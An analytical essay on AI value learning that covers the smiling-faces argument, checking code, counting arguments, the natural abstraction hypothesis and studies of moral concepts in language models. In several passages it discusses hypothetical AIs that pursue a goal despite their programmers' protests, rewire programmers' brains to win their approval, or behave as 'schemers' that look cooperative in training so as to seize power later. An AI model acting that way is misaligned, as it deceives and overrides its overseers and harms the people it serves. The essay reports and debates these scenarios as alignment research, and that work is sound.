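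In the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, the opening commenter answered that neither Yudkowsky nor his colleagues believed in the doctrine. In their view, the AI listens to its programmers' protests and learns that they now regard its goal as a mistake. This changes little, because the AI has no goal of doing what they want. Another participant suggested that Loosemore's real target was "value infallibility". Suppose the programmers tell the nanny to make people's brain chemistry resemble a set of recorded samples. It may accept advice about chemistry, but talk of human rights or true happiness has no bearing on whether the chemistry resembles the samples.

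Loosemore replied that the doctrine was only his shorthand for how the machine behaves in these scenarios, where it sees overwhelming evidence that its plan defeats the purpose of its goal and carries out the plan anyway. Someone then pointed out that he had conflated two ideas. A machine might do something foolish because it can't believe that it is wrong, or it might know that its makers think the plan foolish and carry it out anyway. Loosemore said he meant something close to the latter. But then his claim that the machine contradicts itself seems to fail. A machine is inconsistent if it knows it makes errors and also believes that it can't, but not if it correctly predicts everyone's objections and pursues its goal regardless. For example, a chess program that beats a child isn't contradicting itself, even if it knows that her parents hoped she would win.

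Loosemore also had a better argument. He accepted that some planning mechanisms really would behave in these crazy ways, but he thought a machine built on them would have done so throughout its development and would never have learned enough to outwit anybody. This conflicts directly with Yudkowsky's account of a system that looks well behaved while it is weak. A machine with generally erratic goals would probably misbehave early, as Loosemore expected, but a machine whose goal agrees with its makers' in every situation it can yet reach would show no sign of a problem.

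One participant also objected that goal stability depends on how a machine is built, and that Yudkowsky's side was treating a feature of one architecture as universal. When someone answered that programs simply execute their code, the objector replied that a program that crashes is also executing its code, yet nobody says its goal was to crash. This objection limits the slogan to systems that have a stable target. The designers of a machine that can revise its goals would still have to get the revision process right, which makes the objection less reassuring than it might seem.

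Loosemore's most useful suggestion was what he called checking code, a part of the program that compares the machine's motives with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea in 2011, but added that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do this best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, because a machine that has to check with the programmers before it acts would have to ask them before rewiring them.

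Yudkowsky and Loosemore were describing different machines. Yudkowsky's tries to maximize its programmers' satisfaction, and one way to do that is to rewire them. Loosemore's has to ask people before it takes any action, so it can't rewire someone without asking and still follow its rules. Loosemore's design is clearly safer, but the designers still have to convey to the machine what counts as asking and what counts as an honest answer.

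A machine that chose its actions by its own best estimate of what people meant would go further than either. Hibbard's argument from human agreement fits this design best. The machine's goal would depend directly on its knowledge of people, so as it became more intelligent it would sort cases more as they do. Almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not what Hibbard was asking for, and that would be enough reason for this machine not to make one. But neither of his designs works this way. In 2001 the machine pursued the output of a fixed recognizer, and in 2004 it pursued the output of a recognizer that was itself pursuing agreement. A machine that acted on what people meant would also be difficult to build, because during training its behavior would be very hard to distinguish from that of a machine that did whatever earned people's approval. And it would have little evidence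 of what people meant in cases they have never thought about, or where they disagree about what they want.

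## How many concepts fit the same labels, and which one is learned

Hibbard did not specify the learning algorithm, but premises 2 and 3 apply to any algorithm that learns from labels. Premise 2 is that many concepts agree with all the labels, and anyone can check this by counting them in a small case.

### Counting the concepts

Suppose four yes/no attributes describe a face: whether the mouth curves upward, whether the teeth show, whether the eyes are open, and whether the face belongs to a living person. These give 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 kinds of face. A concept is a choice of which kinds count as smiles, so there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possible concepts.

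If a trainer labels ten of the 16 faces, each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, leaving 2<sup>6</sup> = 64, one for every way of sorting the six unlabelled faces. For each unlabelled face, 32 of these concepts count it as a smile and 32 don't. A learner that treats all 64 alike can therefore only guess, even though it has seen most of the faces. If all the trainer's photographs show living people, she can label at most eight faces, and her labels don't determine whether any statue or drawing counts as a smile.

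Six months before *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky did a similar count in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), adapting a textbook example about which days are good for tennis. The sky takes three values, and temperature, humidity and wind take two each, which makes 24 kinds of day and 2<sup>24</sup> = 16,777,216 possible concepts. He compared this with a learner that can only fix the value of an attribute or ignore it, as in "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind". That learner has 109 concepts to choose from. He estimated that with forty yes/no attributes, such a learner could find the right concept from about 64 examples if each one ruled out half of the remaining concepts. A learner that allows every concept would need over a trillion examples, because it would have to see every possible case.

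The restricted learner is faster, but it cannot express "sunny or warm". If the trainer has that rule in mind, the learner will never find it, however many days she labels. Yudkowsky concluded that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", because the bias rules out far more concepts than the evidence does.

Yudkowsky later gave the count for pictures. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, which is the same number as before only by coincidence. There are 2<sup>65,536</sup> such images, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2<sup>(2<sup>65,536</sup>)</sup> concepts that sort them into smiles and everything else. Some stored copies of the essay have lost the superscripts and print the number of images as "265536", which is far too small.

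### Grue and no free lunch

Philosophers knew of this problem long before machine learning. In 1955 Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". In one version, an object is grue if it is green and first examined before 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before 2050. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules disagree about emeralds not examined before 2050.

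Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the vocabulary. "Green" seems simpler to English speakers because its definition doesn't mention a date, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". A preference for simple rules therefore needs a language in which to measure simplicity, and the examples don't supply one.

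The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results related to this puzzle. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes one form, in which all learners have exactly the same accuracy when it is averaged uniformly over all learning problems. In the example of the 16 faces, any learner's guesses about the six unlabelled faces will get three right on average across the 64 remaining concepts, which is no better than guessing at random.

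However, the theorem depends on that uniform average. The pseudonymous blogger Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the theorem would matter in practice only if people drew their problems at random from all possible ones. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems tend to produce far less complex data than a random draw would, and that neural networks are also biased toward low complexity. In their experiments, even language models with random, untrained weights were biased toward generating low-complexity sequences. The theorem shows that a learner needs a bias, but not that the biases of actual learners are bad.

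### What a sample guarantees

Learning theory has a more encouraging result. Suppose a learner considers a finite set *H* of concepts, one of which is correct, and always picks a concept that fits all *m* labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the concept it picks will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, provided that

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |*H*| is the number of concepts in the set. The proof is short. A concept with an error rate above ε gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and gets *m* in a row right with probability less than (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εm</sup>. There are at most |*H*| such concepts, so the chance that any of them fits all the labels is at most |*H*|e<sup>−εm</sup>. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

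A set of 2<sup>1000</sup> concepts is large enough to include everything that a description of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, can specify. If ε and δ are both 0.01, then ln|*H*| is about 693 and ln(1/δ) about 4.6, so roughly 69,800 labelled examples are enough. So few are needed for a 302-digit number of concepts because the formula uses only that number's logarithm. But for the full set of concepts on Yudkowsky's images, the formula doesn't help, because it requires about 69 times as many examples as there are images.

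So a huge number of concepts doesn't by itself make learning hopeless. But like the held-out test in the tank story, the formula covers only cases drawn independently from the same source as the training examples. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call the assumption that cases are drawn this way crucial, and note that it amounts to a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. If the source is a collection of snapshots, it contains no molecular smiley faces, so a concept could misclassify all such faces without raising its error rate.

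The formula also assumes that the correct concept is in the set. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. With a small set, good performance on the training examples is a reliable sign of good performance on similar cases, but even the best concept in the set may be poor. Whether the set suits the task depends on its designer's knowledge of the subject, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

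### Which concepts neural networks prefer

Modern neural networks don't fit this theory well. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, so they can evidently represent absurd concepts. Yet when trained on the real labels, the same networks did well on new images, and they did nearly as well when the experimenters switched off the usual techniques for discouraging complicated solutions. Something else must favour some of the concepts that fit the labels over others.

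One explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights, its adjustable numbers, produce some concepts than others. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko review the evidence in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026). In 2019 Pérez and colleagues found that random weights are many orders of magnitude more likely to produce some functions than others, and that the likelihood falls roughly exponentially as a function becomes more complex. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that altering networks to weaken the bias also made them generalize worse.

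Suppose a learner tries random weights until it finds some that fit every label. If random weights produce the correct function with probability *p*, the learner behaves roughly as though it were choosing from a set of 1/*p* concepts. Learning a function with probability 2<sup>−1000</sup> would therefore take roughly the 69,800 examples that the formula gives for 2<sup>1000</sup> concepts, even if the network can represent vastly more functions than that.

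Earlier experiments had disagreed about how much of the bias comes from the network itself and how much from gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. Pakman and colleagues tested this on small networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They used a technique from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. They then compared the test accuracy of a typical setting that fits all the training images with that of a network trained by gradient descent. The figures below are for their basic network, with about 76,000 weights, on handwritten digits.

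| Training images | Typical random weights that fit them all | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Guessing among ten digits is right 10% of the time, and a concept picked uniformly from all those that fit the training images would do about as well on new images. Weights picked uniformly from all those that fit 600 training images got 75%, so the preference for concepts that work on new images is largely built into the network. Gradient descent adds to this preference, usually most when data are scarce, though for a deeper network on the same digits its advantage over randomly picked weights grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 training images. These networks are tiny by current standards, and the test digits came from the same collection as the training digits.

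Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers an explanation of why some solutions occupy a much larger share of the possible weight settings than others. It covers models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1, and the right output is always zero. If the error is a² + b², both weights have to be close to zero to bring it below 0.0001, and less than 0.01% of the possible settings do so. If the model uses only the product of the weights, so that the error is (ab)², one weight can be very small or both can be fairly small, and about 5.6% of settings meet the same threshold. The theory summarizes this in a number called the learning coefficient, which is lower when the region of good settings shrinks more slowly as the allowed error decreases. Among solutions that fit equally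 well, a Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting by how well it predicts the data, increasingly favours those with a low coefficient as data accumulate. It is less clear how far this result applies to gradient descent.

Two older findings suggest that separate training runs end up with similar solutions. In 2018 Felix Draxler and colleagues showed that a continuous path of low error can connect the weights from two different runs, so the two solutions were not isolated from each other. In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues found that separately trained networks organize their internal representations in much the same way. If each network represents an input by its similarity to a shared set of reference examples, one network can use another's representations without further training. But two networks can give the same answers on ordinary data and still classify a molecular smiley face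 differently, and neither experiment tested inputs that unusual.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are wary of the word "simplicity" in these explanations. The classical guarantee is about small sets of concepts, and it holds even if every concept in the set is complicated. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single trained network to good performance on new cases. How simple a concept is also depends on the encoding, which is Goodman's problem again. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small already acts as a strong preference for algorithmic simplicity, but it also notes that one could choose a programming language that makes almost anything count as simple on finite data.

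Simplicity bias would explain why no practical network counts one particular cat and one particular galaxy as the only new smiles. But the rule "two eyes above an upturned curve" isn't contrived in that way. It seems easier to describe than "a person smiling", and much easier than "a happy person", though these descriptions don't show which rule is simpler for a given network. The same preference for simple rules that protects a learner from grue could therefore lead it to learn the curve rule.

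### Do large counts tell us what to expect?

In 2024 researchers disputed whether counts like these are evidence about the goals a trained AI will have. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed an argument that training might well produce "schemers", systems that behave well in order to gain power later. According to this argument, almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to perform well in training, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific goal. Since more goals fit schemers than honest systems, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal. Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always memorize their training data and fail on anything new.

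Their example is a network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has over 430 million digits. The experimenters trained the network on 992 problems. Of all the functions that get those 992 right, the fraction that also gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Such networks do generalize to new problems, although a counting argument implies that they should fail.

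Training can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on images outside the training set. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. Many of them lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of the new images right. Belrose and Pope blame the counting argument's failure on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities it assigns depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

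The parody doesn't refute the 2008 argument as Yudkowsky stated it. He used the number of concepts that fit the labels to show that the learner's bias almost entirely determines which one is learned, and Belrose and Pope agree. They think the bias generally leads to what people want, since deep learning would otherwise have no commercial value. But inferring that the learned concept is probably wrong just because many concepts fit the labels is the mistake they describe. Their main evidence comes from test problems much like the training problems, though they also cite work by John Miller and colleagues in which training performance predicted performance on fairly different test sets.

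The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that one should count weight settings instead of functions. Simple functions then get more weight, and the argument no longer implies that networks will fail at addition. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, later added that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because a short specification leaves many bits free to take any value. He compared the specification "The goal is helpfulness" with the shorter, unfinished "The goal is", where whatever is in memory after the word "is" would become the goal. So a preference for short specifications could favour a more or less arbitrary goal. This works only if the system can already scheme, because it has to work out that giving the right answers in training will serve that goal. Byrnes accepted this condition because he was discussing very powerful AI.

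The blogger Zack M. Davis asked what counting the possibilities adds once they are weighted by simplicity. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another commenter answered that under every reasonable weighting, most of the weight still falls on goals that differ from human values. Davis objected that a similar argument would rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis, and assistants that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training, all of which exist.

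*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, made the point about indifference with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, one draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draws a random chord. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the chord, and the post argues that the same is true of drawing an AI's goals.

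One reader objected that friendly goals will be rare in almost any space of goals unless someone builds very specific information into that space. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. He or she replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs quite reliably. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but said this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how people actually train these systems.

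This seems about right. Many concepts fit the smiling-face labels, so anyone who claims that the AI will learn the right one has to explain why. But we can't tell from the number of concepts alone how likely the AI is to learn a wrong one.

### Unpredictable, or predictably wrong

A related argument followed the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It concerned a drawing in "Deadly By Default", an essay by a MIRI staff member. Teal lines in the drawing represent the tests an AI has to pass, and a black shape represents the AI. Several very different shapes fit the lines equally well, and most look nothing like the one the developers wanted.

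In a later comment, the essay's author answered in advance the objection that training would favour the simplest shape. Tigers evolved to be hard for deer to see, but deer are bad at telling orange from green, so nothing stopped tigers from becoming bright orange. Similarly, selecting an AI by its behaviour constrains only what the tests measure. A shape might look simple in the two dimensions of the drawing and be very strange in a third.

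Davis replied that the drawing was still misleading because it treats a very complicated shape as no less likely than a plain one, although networks favour simple functions. A second defender accepted that networks have this preference but said it didn't solve the developers' problem. They don't know which data would identify the function they want, so the simplest function that fits their data may still be one they never intended. Davis agreed that this could happen but said it was a different problem. The defender was describing developers who don't know which teal lines to draw, whereas the drawing suggests that the black shape could be almost anything whatever lines they draw.

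The two claims are easy to confuse because, under either one, training produces an AI that nobody wanted. If training is unpredictable, two runs on the same data could produce quite different concepts, and studying the data would help very little. Chapter 4 of the book tends toward this view of the preferences of powerful AI. If training predictably yields something unintended, separate runs will tend to produce similar concepts that differ from the one the designer intended, and someone who understood the data well enough could foresee the mistake. Edward Fredkin made this kind of prediction when he objected to the tank detector on the basis of the pictures alone.

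Davis cited the low-error paths and the shared latent spaces as evidence that training is fairly predictable. He suggested that singular learning theory might explain this, though he said he was no expert in it. He also asked how developers could shape language models with human or AI feedback if the results were close to arbitrary. This is good evidence about the systems people have built so far, but weaker evidence about how such systems would sort cases far outside their training. Predictability is also only useful to a designer who can tell which concept the data will teach, and image classifiers sometimes rely on patterns that people don't notice. Davis thought it quite probable that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and was criticizing one explanation of why it would.

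The smiling-faces argument depends only on the claim that training can predictably produce a concept the designer did not intend. If "two eyes above an upturned curve" is the simplest rule that fits the labels, the network may learn it in every training run. A designer who trained the network ten times and found that all ten results agreed would then have no warning that anything was wrong.

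## Concepts whose boundaries depend on human values

A designer whose network has learned "two eyes above an upturned curve" can add statues and drawings to her negative examples. Premise 4 implies that such repairs will eventually fail, because the boundary she intends depends partly on values that had no effect on her labels. Yudkowsky argued for this premise in *Magical Categories* and *Unnatural Categories*, both published on the same day in 2008. "Value-dependent category" is a clearer name for what he called an unnatural category, because he didn't mean that such categories are worthless or arbitrary.

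### Water, poison and paperclips

Other categories follow clusters of properties that occur together in the world. A clear, tasteless substance that is liquid at room temperature will almost certainly freeze at about 0 °C and dissolve salt. Anyone who groups such samples together as "water" can therefore predict properties they haven't observed. "Tree" works the same way. A learner has a reason to form these categories whatever its goals are, because they improve its predictions.

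"Poison" is less simple, because what hemlock and cyanide have in common is their effect on a human body, which one can test for but can't see by looking at them. Yudkowsky imagines one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys most of the brain, leaving just enough to keep the body breathing in a hospital. People call the brain poison fatal and the kidney poison merely dangerous. Predicting the poisons' effects doesn't require this distinction. People make it because they care far more about a brain than about one of two kidneys. "True happiness" depends on values even more directly. Yudkowsky thought that whether permanent electrical stimulation of the pleasure centre counts as true happiness depends on whether one considers that kind of pleasure a good thing.

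The same word can belong to either kind of category, depending on its use. Most people who find a strange object that might be a paperclip can check whether it holds papers together. Someone who wanted a universe full of paperclips for their own sake would have no such test, and would have to decide whether a molecular paperclip was a real one. An AI trained on clips, staples and gluesticks couldn't discover that decision by experimenting on the object.

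A commenter on the essay argued that in ordinary talk, people whose concepts differ slightly still pick out the same things, because the objects they would disagree about don't exist. If such objects appear later, people can make up new words. But a powerful machine creates things to meet its goal, so the goal has to be right about objects that don't exist yet. By this reasoning, even the boundary of "tree" would depend on human values if a machine had to cover a continent with trees. Premise 4 therefore covers more concepts than it first appears to, and networks that recognize ordinary trees offer only limited reassurance.

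### Terri Schiavo and the ancient Greeks

Both essays use the case of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman who suffered severe brain damage in 1990. Her husband and her parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube, and she died in 2005 after it was removed. Yudkowsky asks what an AI could learn about her case from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece.

Suppose the AI is considering two rules. Under the breathing rule, a person is alive as long as the body breathes. Under the brain rule, a person is alive as long as enough of the brain works to support a mind. In ancient Greece, someone who lost that much of the brain soon stopped breathing too, so the rules agree about every picture. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of the labels on the odds between them:

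odds after the labels = odds before × P(labels | breathing rule) / P(labels | brain rule).

Both rules predict every label equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many pictures there are. How the AI classifies Schiavo then depends entirely on its inductive bias. A few ancient patients presumably did linger in comas, so the fraction might not be exactly 1, but it would be close.

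Modern hospital pictures would cover cases like Terri Schiavo's, but whoever labelled them would have to take a side. In *Terri Schiavo*, George describes a crucial line between people who hold that every human life has equal worth, whatever the person's stage of development or infirmity, and people who value the life of a person but not "mere biological human life". The two groups could agree about every brain scan and still disagree about whether to remove her feeding tube.

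Farah and Heberlein (2007), in *Personhood and Neuroscience*, reviewed attempts to define a person in psychological and neurological terms, and found none that was both specific and non-arbitrary. They proposed that the concept corresponds to no real category in the world and comes from an evolved brain system that develops innately. If they are right, a learner that studied only patients would find no cluster to match the word "person". It might do better by studying the people who judge whether a patient is a person, since the brain system behind those judgements is part of the world.

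### A rescue that goes wrong

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that does no learning and keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so he uses a photograph to select her and asks for outcomes in which her body is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she may fall out of a window and break her neck instead.

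In Yudkowsky's example, a man who wishes to save his mother wants her alive, unhurt and preferably not terrified. He would sacrifice the family dog to save her, but not another person. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The device wouldn't necessarily produce the explosion, because it only multiplies existing odds. If a rescue had a 1 in 100 chance and a suitable explosion 1 in 10 million, the rescue would start out 100,000 times as likely. The explosion would become likelier only if the device favoured it by more than that factor. Still, the wish leaves out nearly everything the owner cares about, however much the device changes the odds. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky said the essay was about how complex a goal the machine needs, and rejected reading it as a claim that AI would struggle to understand human values.

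### Three problems with different remedies

These essays claim that the concept is complex, that the data lack the information needed to learn it, and that people themselves have not yet decided whether it covers a given case. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the others.

Complexity is the least serious problem. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description would cover all the judgements a person would make, though he thinks it would be long. Under the learning guarantee given earlier, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the description, so a concept that takes a million bits to describe needs about 69 million examples. That is a large number, but more data of the same kind would solve the problem, and a learner that already had most of the component concepts would need less.

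More data of the same kind doesn't help if the labelled examples lack the necessary information. Almost everyone would reject the molecular smiley face, for example, but the examples don't show that. Solving this requires either different data, such as a label for that object, or a machine that checks with a person before it acts.

Yudkowsky warned that "ask me" is harder than it sounds, because the machine also has to learn what counts as asking, as "me" and as saying yes. One commenter imagined identifying himself to the machine by his DNA sequence, brain scans and records of his life. The machine then meets a rival superintelligence that has simulated vast numbers of beings who fit this description but desperately want pebbles sorted correctly, so it starts helping to sort pebbles. This is a problem for a machine that may face such a rival, but asking the designer would work well enough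 in a laboratory where she is sitting at the keyboard.

Asking people about a case they haven't decided doesn't settle it. They have to argue it out, which Yudkowsky says is what moral arguments are for, and the machine should avoid the case until they have. He mentions a similarly cautious policy of treating beings as people when it is uncertain whether they are. Undecided cases also fit the smiling-faces argument less well than he suggests. If the designers have no definite intention about a case, the learned concept can't be wrong about it, but there is a danger that the machine will settle the question before they do.

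Premise 4 therefore depends mainly on information being missing from the dataset. The wishes essay shows that human values are complex, which makes a given dataset more likely to omit something important but doesn't prove that it does.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has given the best-developed reason to think that machines will learn human concepts anyway. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), he suggests that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural". A natural concept is a fairly short summary of part of the world that contains all the information about it that matters far away.

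The position of each molecule in a tree has some effect on things a kilometre away, but the random motion of the air in between obscures it. At that distance, only information like the tree's size, species and location remains relevant. A system with limited memory that has to predict distant events benefits from storing that summary and discarding the rest, so systems with different designs should arrive at much the same concept of a tree. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth pointed out that in many neural networks a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, responds to trees.

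Wentworth thought that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, and he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict the world would contain a simple representation of human values. One might object that human values are too messy to have a short summary, since evolution put them together from whatever happened to work, but Wentworth replied that evolution made trees in the same way.

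He was much less confident that a machine would act on that representation. He planned to train another learner on imperfect data about what people want, with access to the system that already represented human values. The data would have to be good enough to point to those values, but too noisy for the learner to work out how people had collected it and aim at that instead. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working and the whole path about 10%.

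Wentworth's 2021 statement covers the inputs to human values, his term for the objects and categories that people care about. He has since said he is agnostic about whether the values themselves are natural abstractions. The distinction matters here because two machines could have identical concepts of "brain", "breathing" and "patient" and still reach different judgments about Schiavo.

A machine that has to predict people would probably need some representation of what they value, even if no alien would ever think of it. This claim is weaker, but it still helps Hibbard. It resembles one commenter's comparison of a sphere with the shape of a human body. Most civilizations would have the concept of a sphere, but only one that dealt with humans would need a concept of their shape. The machine's representation of human values might still be too complex for a designer to find, or might not cover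 cases people have never faced.

*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's work, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical account of what an abstraction is. The reviewers formally proved several of his results. Such proofs can clarify the account, but researchers still need experiments to find out which concepts trained networks learn. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth writes that if natural abstraction failed completely, powerful AI systems would have alien internal concepts, nobody could faithfully translate human concepts into them, and full alignment with human values would be impossible.

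### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, whether they learn from pictures or text. This idea, called the Platonic representation hypothesis, seemed to support Wentworth.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the original test, in which Huh's group took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. More capable language models tended to match the vision model more often.

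Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with far larger collections. For one pair of models, 13.5% of neighbours matched among 1,024 items, but only 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same model of car. The two kinds of model agreed on broad categories but arranged the details within each category differently.

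Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. To correct for this, they compared each similarity score with the scores for randomly shuffled pairs. When they measured similarity by centred kernel alignment, which compares whole representations, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured it by matching neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

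Researchers have not settled the dispute. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues replied that the critics had used tests of different strength. Looking at only ten neighbours in a much larger collection makes the test stricter, which explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. Correcting for chance can also remove a trend when researchers report only the best match among many layers. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question whether whole representations converge.

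*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of representational similarity, while trained models scored 0.612.

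Networks can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that apparent alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. Two tank detectors that had both learned to recognize cloudy days would have very similar representations, but neither would represent tanks. The finding about detail is more serious for premise 4. Agreement on broad categories is enough to group cars with cars, but a value-dependent boundary often separates things that are alike in most other ways, such as a contented person and one with an electrode in her pleasure centre.

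### From objects to "good"

The closest recent tests for a concept like "happiness" or "good" concern moral judgement in language models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on human text separate kinds of moral concern much as human labels do. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also found distinct but related moral concepts, though only in one family of models. The arrangement of these concepts did not detectably match a grouping that moral psychologists had already proposed.

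Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models distinguish different kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People and models rated the 68 sentences from −10 to +10 for morality and, separately, for grammar. People's moral and grammar ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The model gave −3.77 for grammar to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

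Morality influenced the model's other ratings more than they influenced its moral ratings. Its moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's and were hardly affected by grammar, but its ratings of economic value followed morality (0.73) much more closely than actual prices (0.24). The confusion between morality and grammar appeared mainly in open models, though some closed ones also mixed up morality and price. The confusion went away when the experimenters suppressed the internal activity associated with morality.

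These results are quite encouraging for Hibbard. A small network that learned largely from text can rank actions almost exactly as people do, which suggests that moral concepts may be learnable. But the actions included donating a kidney to a stranger and selling fake cancer medicine, which people hardly disagree about. A high correlation on such sentences is weak evidence that the network would agree with people on the borderline cases that premise 4 depends on.

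Some evidence also suggests that "good" is less stable than "tree". *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' moral judgements across languages. In one analysis, language about fairness made a model more likely to call an action permissible in English, Russian and Chinese, but less likely in Spanish. In another, which used human annotations native to each language, the association with fairness was negative in English and positive in Spanish. Some variation is expected because cultures differ, but the models' patterns only partly matched human ones.

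### What text adds

Yudkowsky's Greek dataset consists of pictures, which don't record anyone's reasons for calling a patient alive or dead, but text often does. George's article explains what divides the two sides in the Schiavo case, and a large collection of text may include many articles like it. A model trained on that text can learn which facts people treated as relevant, which comparisons they drew and which arguments changed their minds, including considerations that the labels don't reflect.

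This is a strong reply to the claim that information is missing, at least for cases that people have discussed. People have written about the molecular smiley face since 2006, nearly always as an example of what a machine should not make. The text used to train a recent model may well include this case, which was absent from the training data of Yudkowsky's imaginary AI.

The reply is weaker where people disagree. A model trained on everything written about the Schiavo case may be able to state both positions better than most people who held them, but the text doesn't contain an agreed answer for it to learn. Its designers would still have to choose an answer, or tell it how to act while the question remains open. For cases nobody has imagined, the model would have to extend the arguments itself, and people could check the result only by thinking the case through.

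## Distribution shift and optimization pressure as two separate causes

Premise 5 combines two causes of failure. It holds that a powerful system reaches cases unlike the training data, which is distribution shift, and that it seeks them out when they score well, which is optimization pressure. A change in the world can present a machine with a case nobody imagined, or the machine can find one by searching for high-scoring options. Either cause can make a system fail without the other, and a remedy for one may not address the other.

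### When the cases change

Let P be the process that supplied the training photographs. Let S(x) be the score that the trained system gives a case x, with high scores for smiles. Under distribution shift, the cases the system scores in use come from a different source, Q, and the system doesn't choose them.

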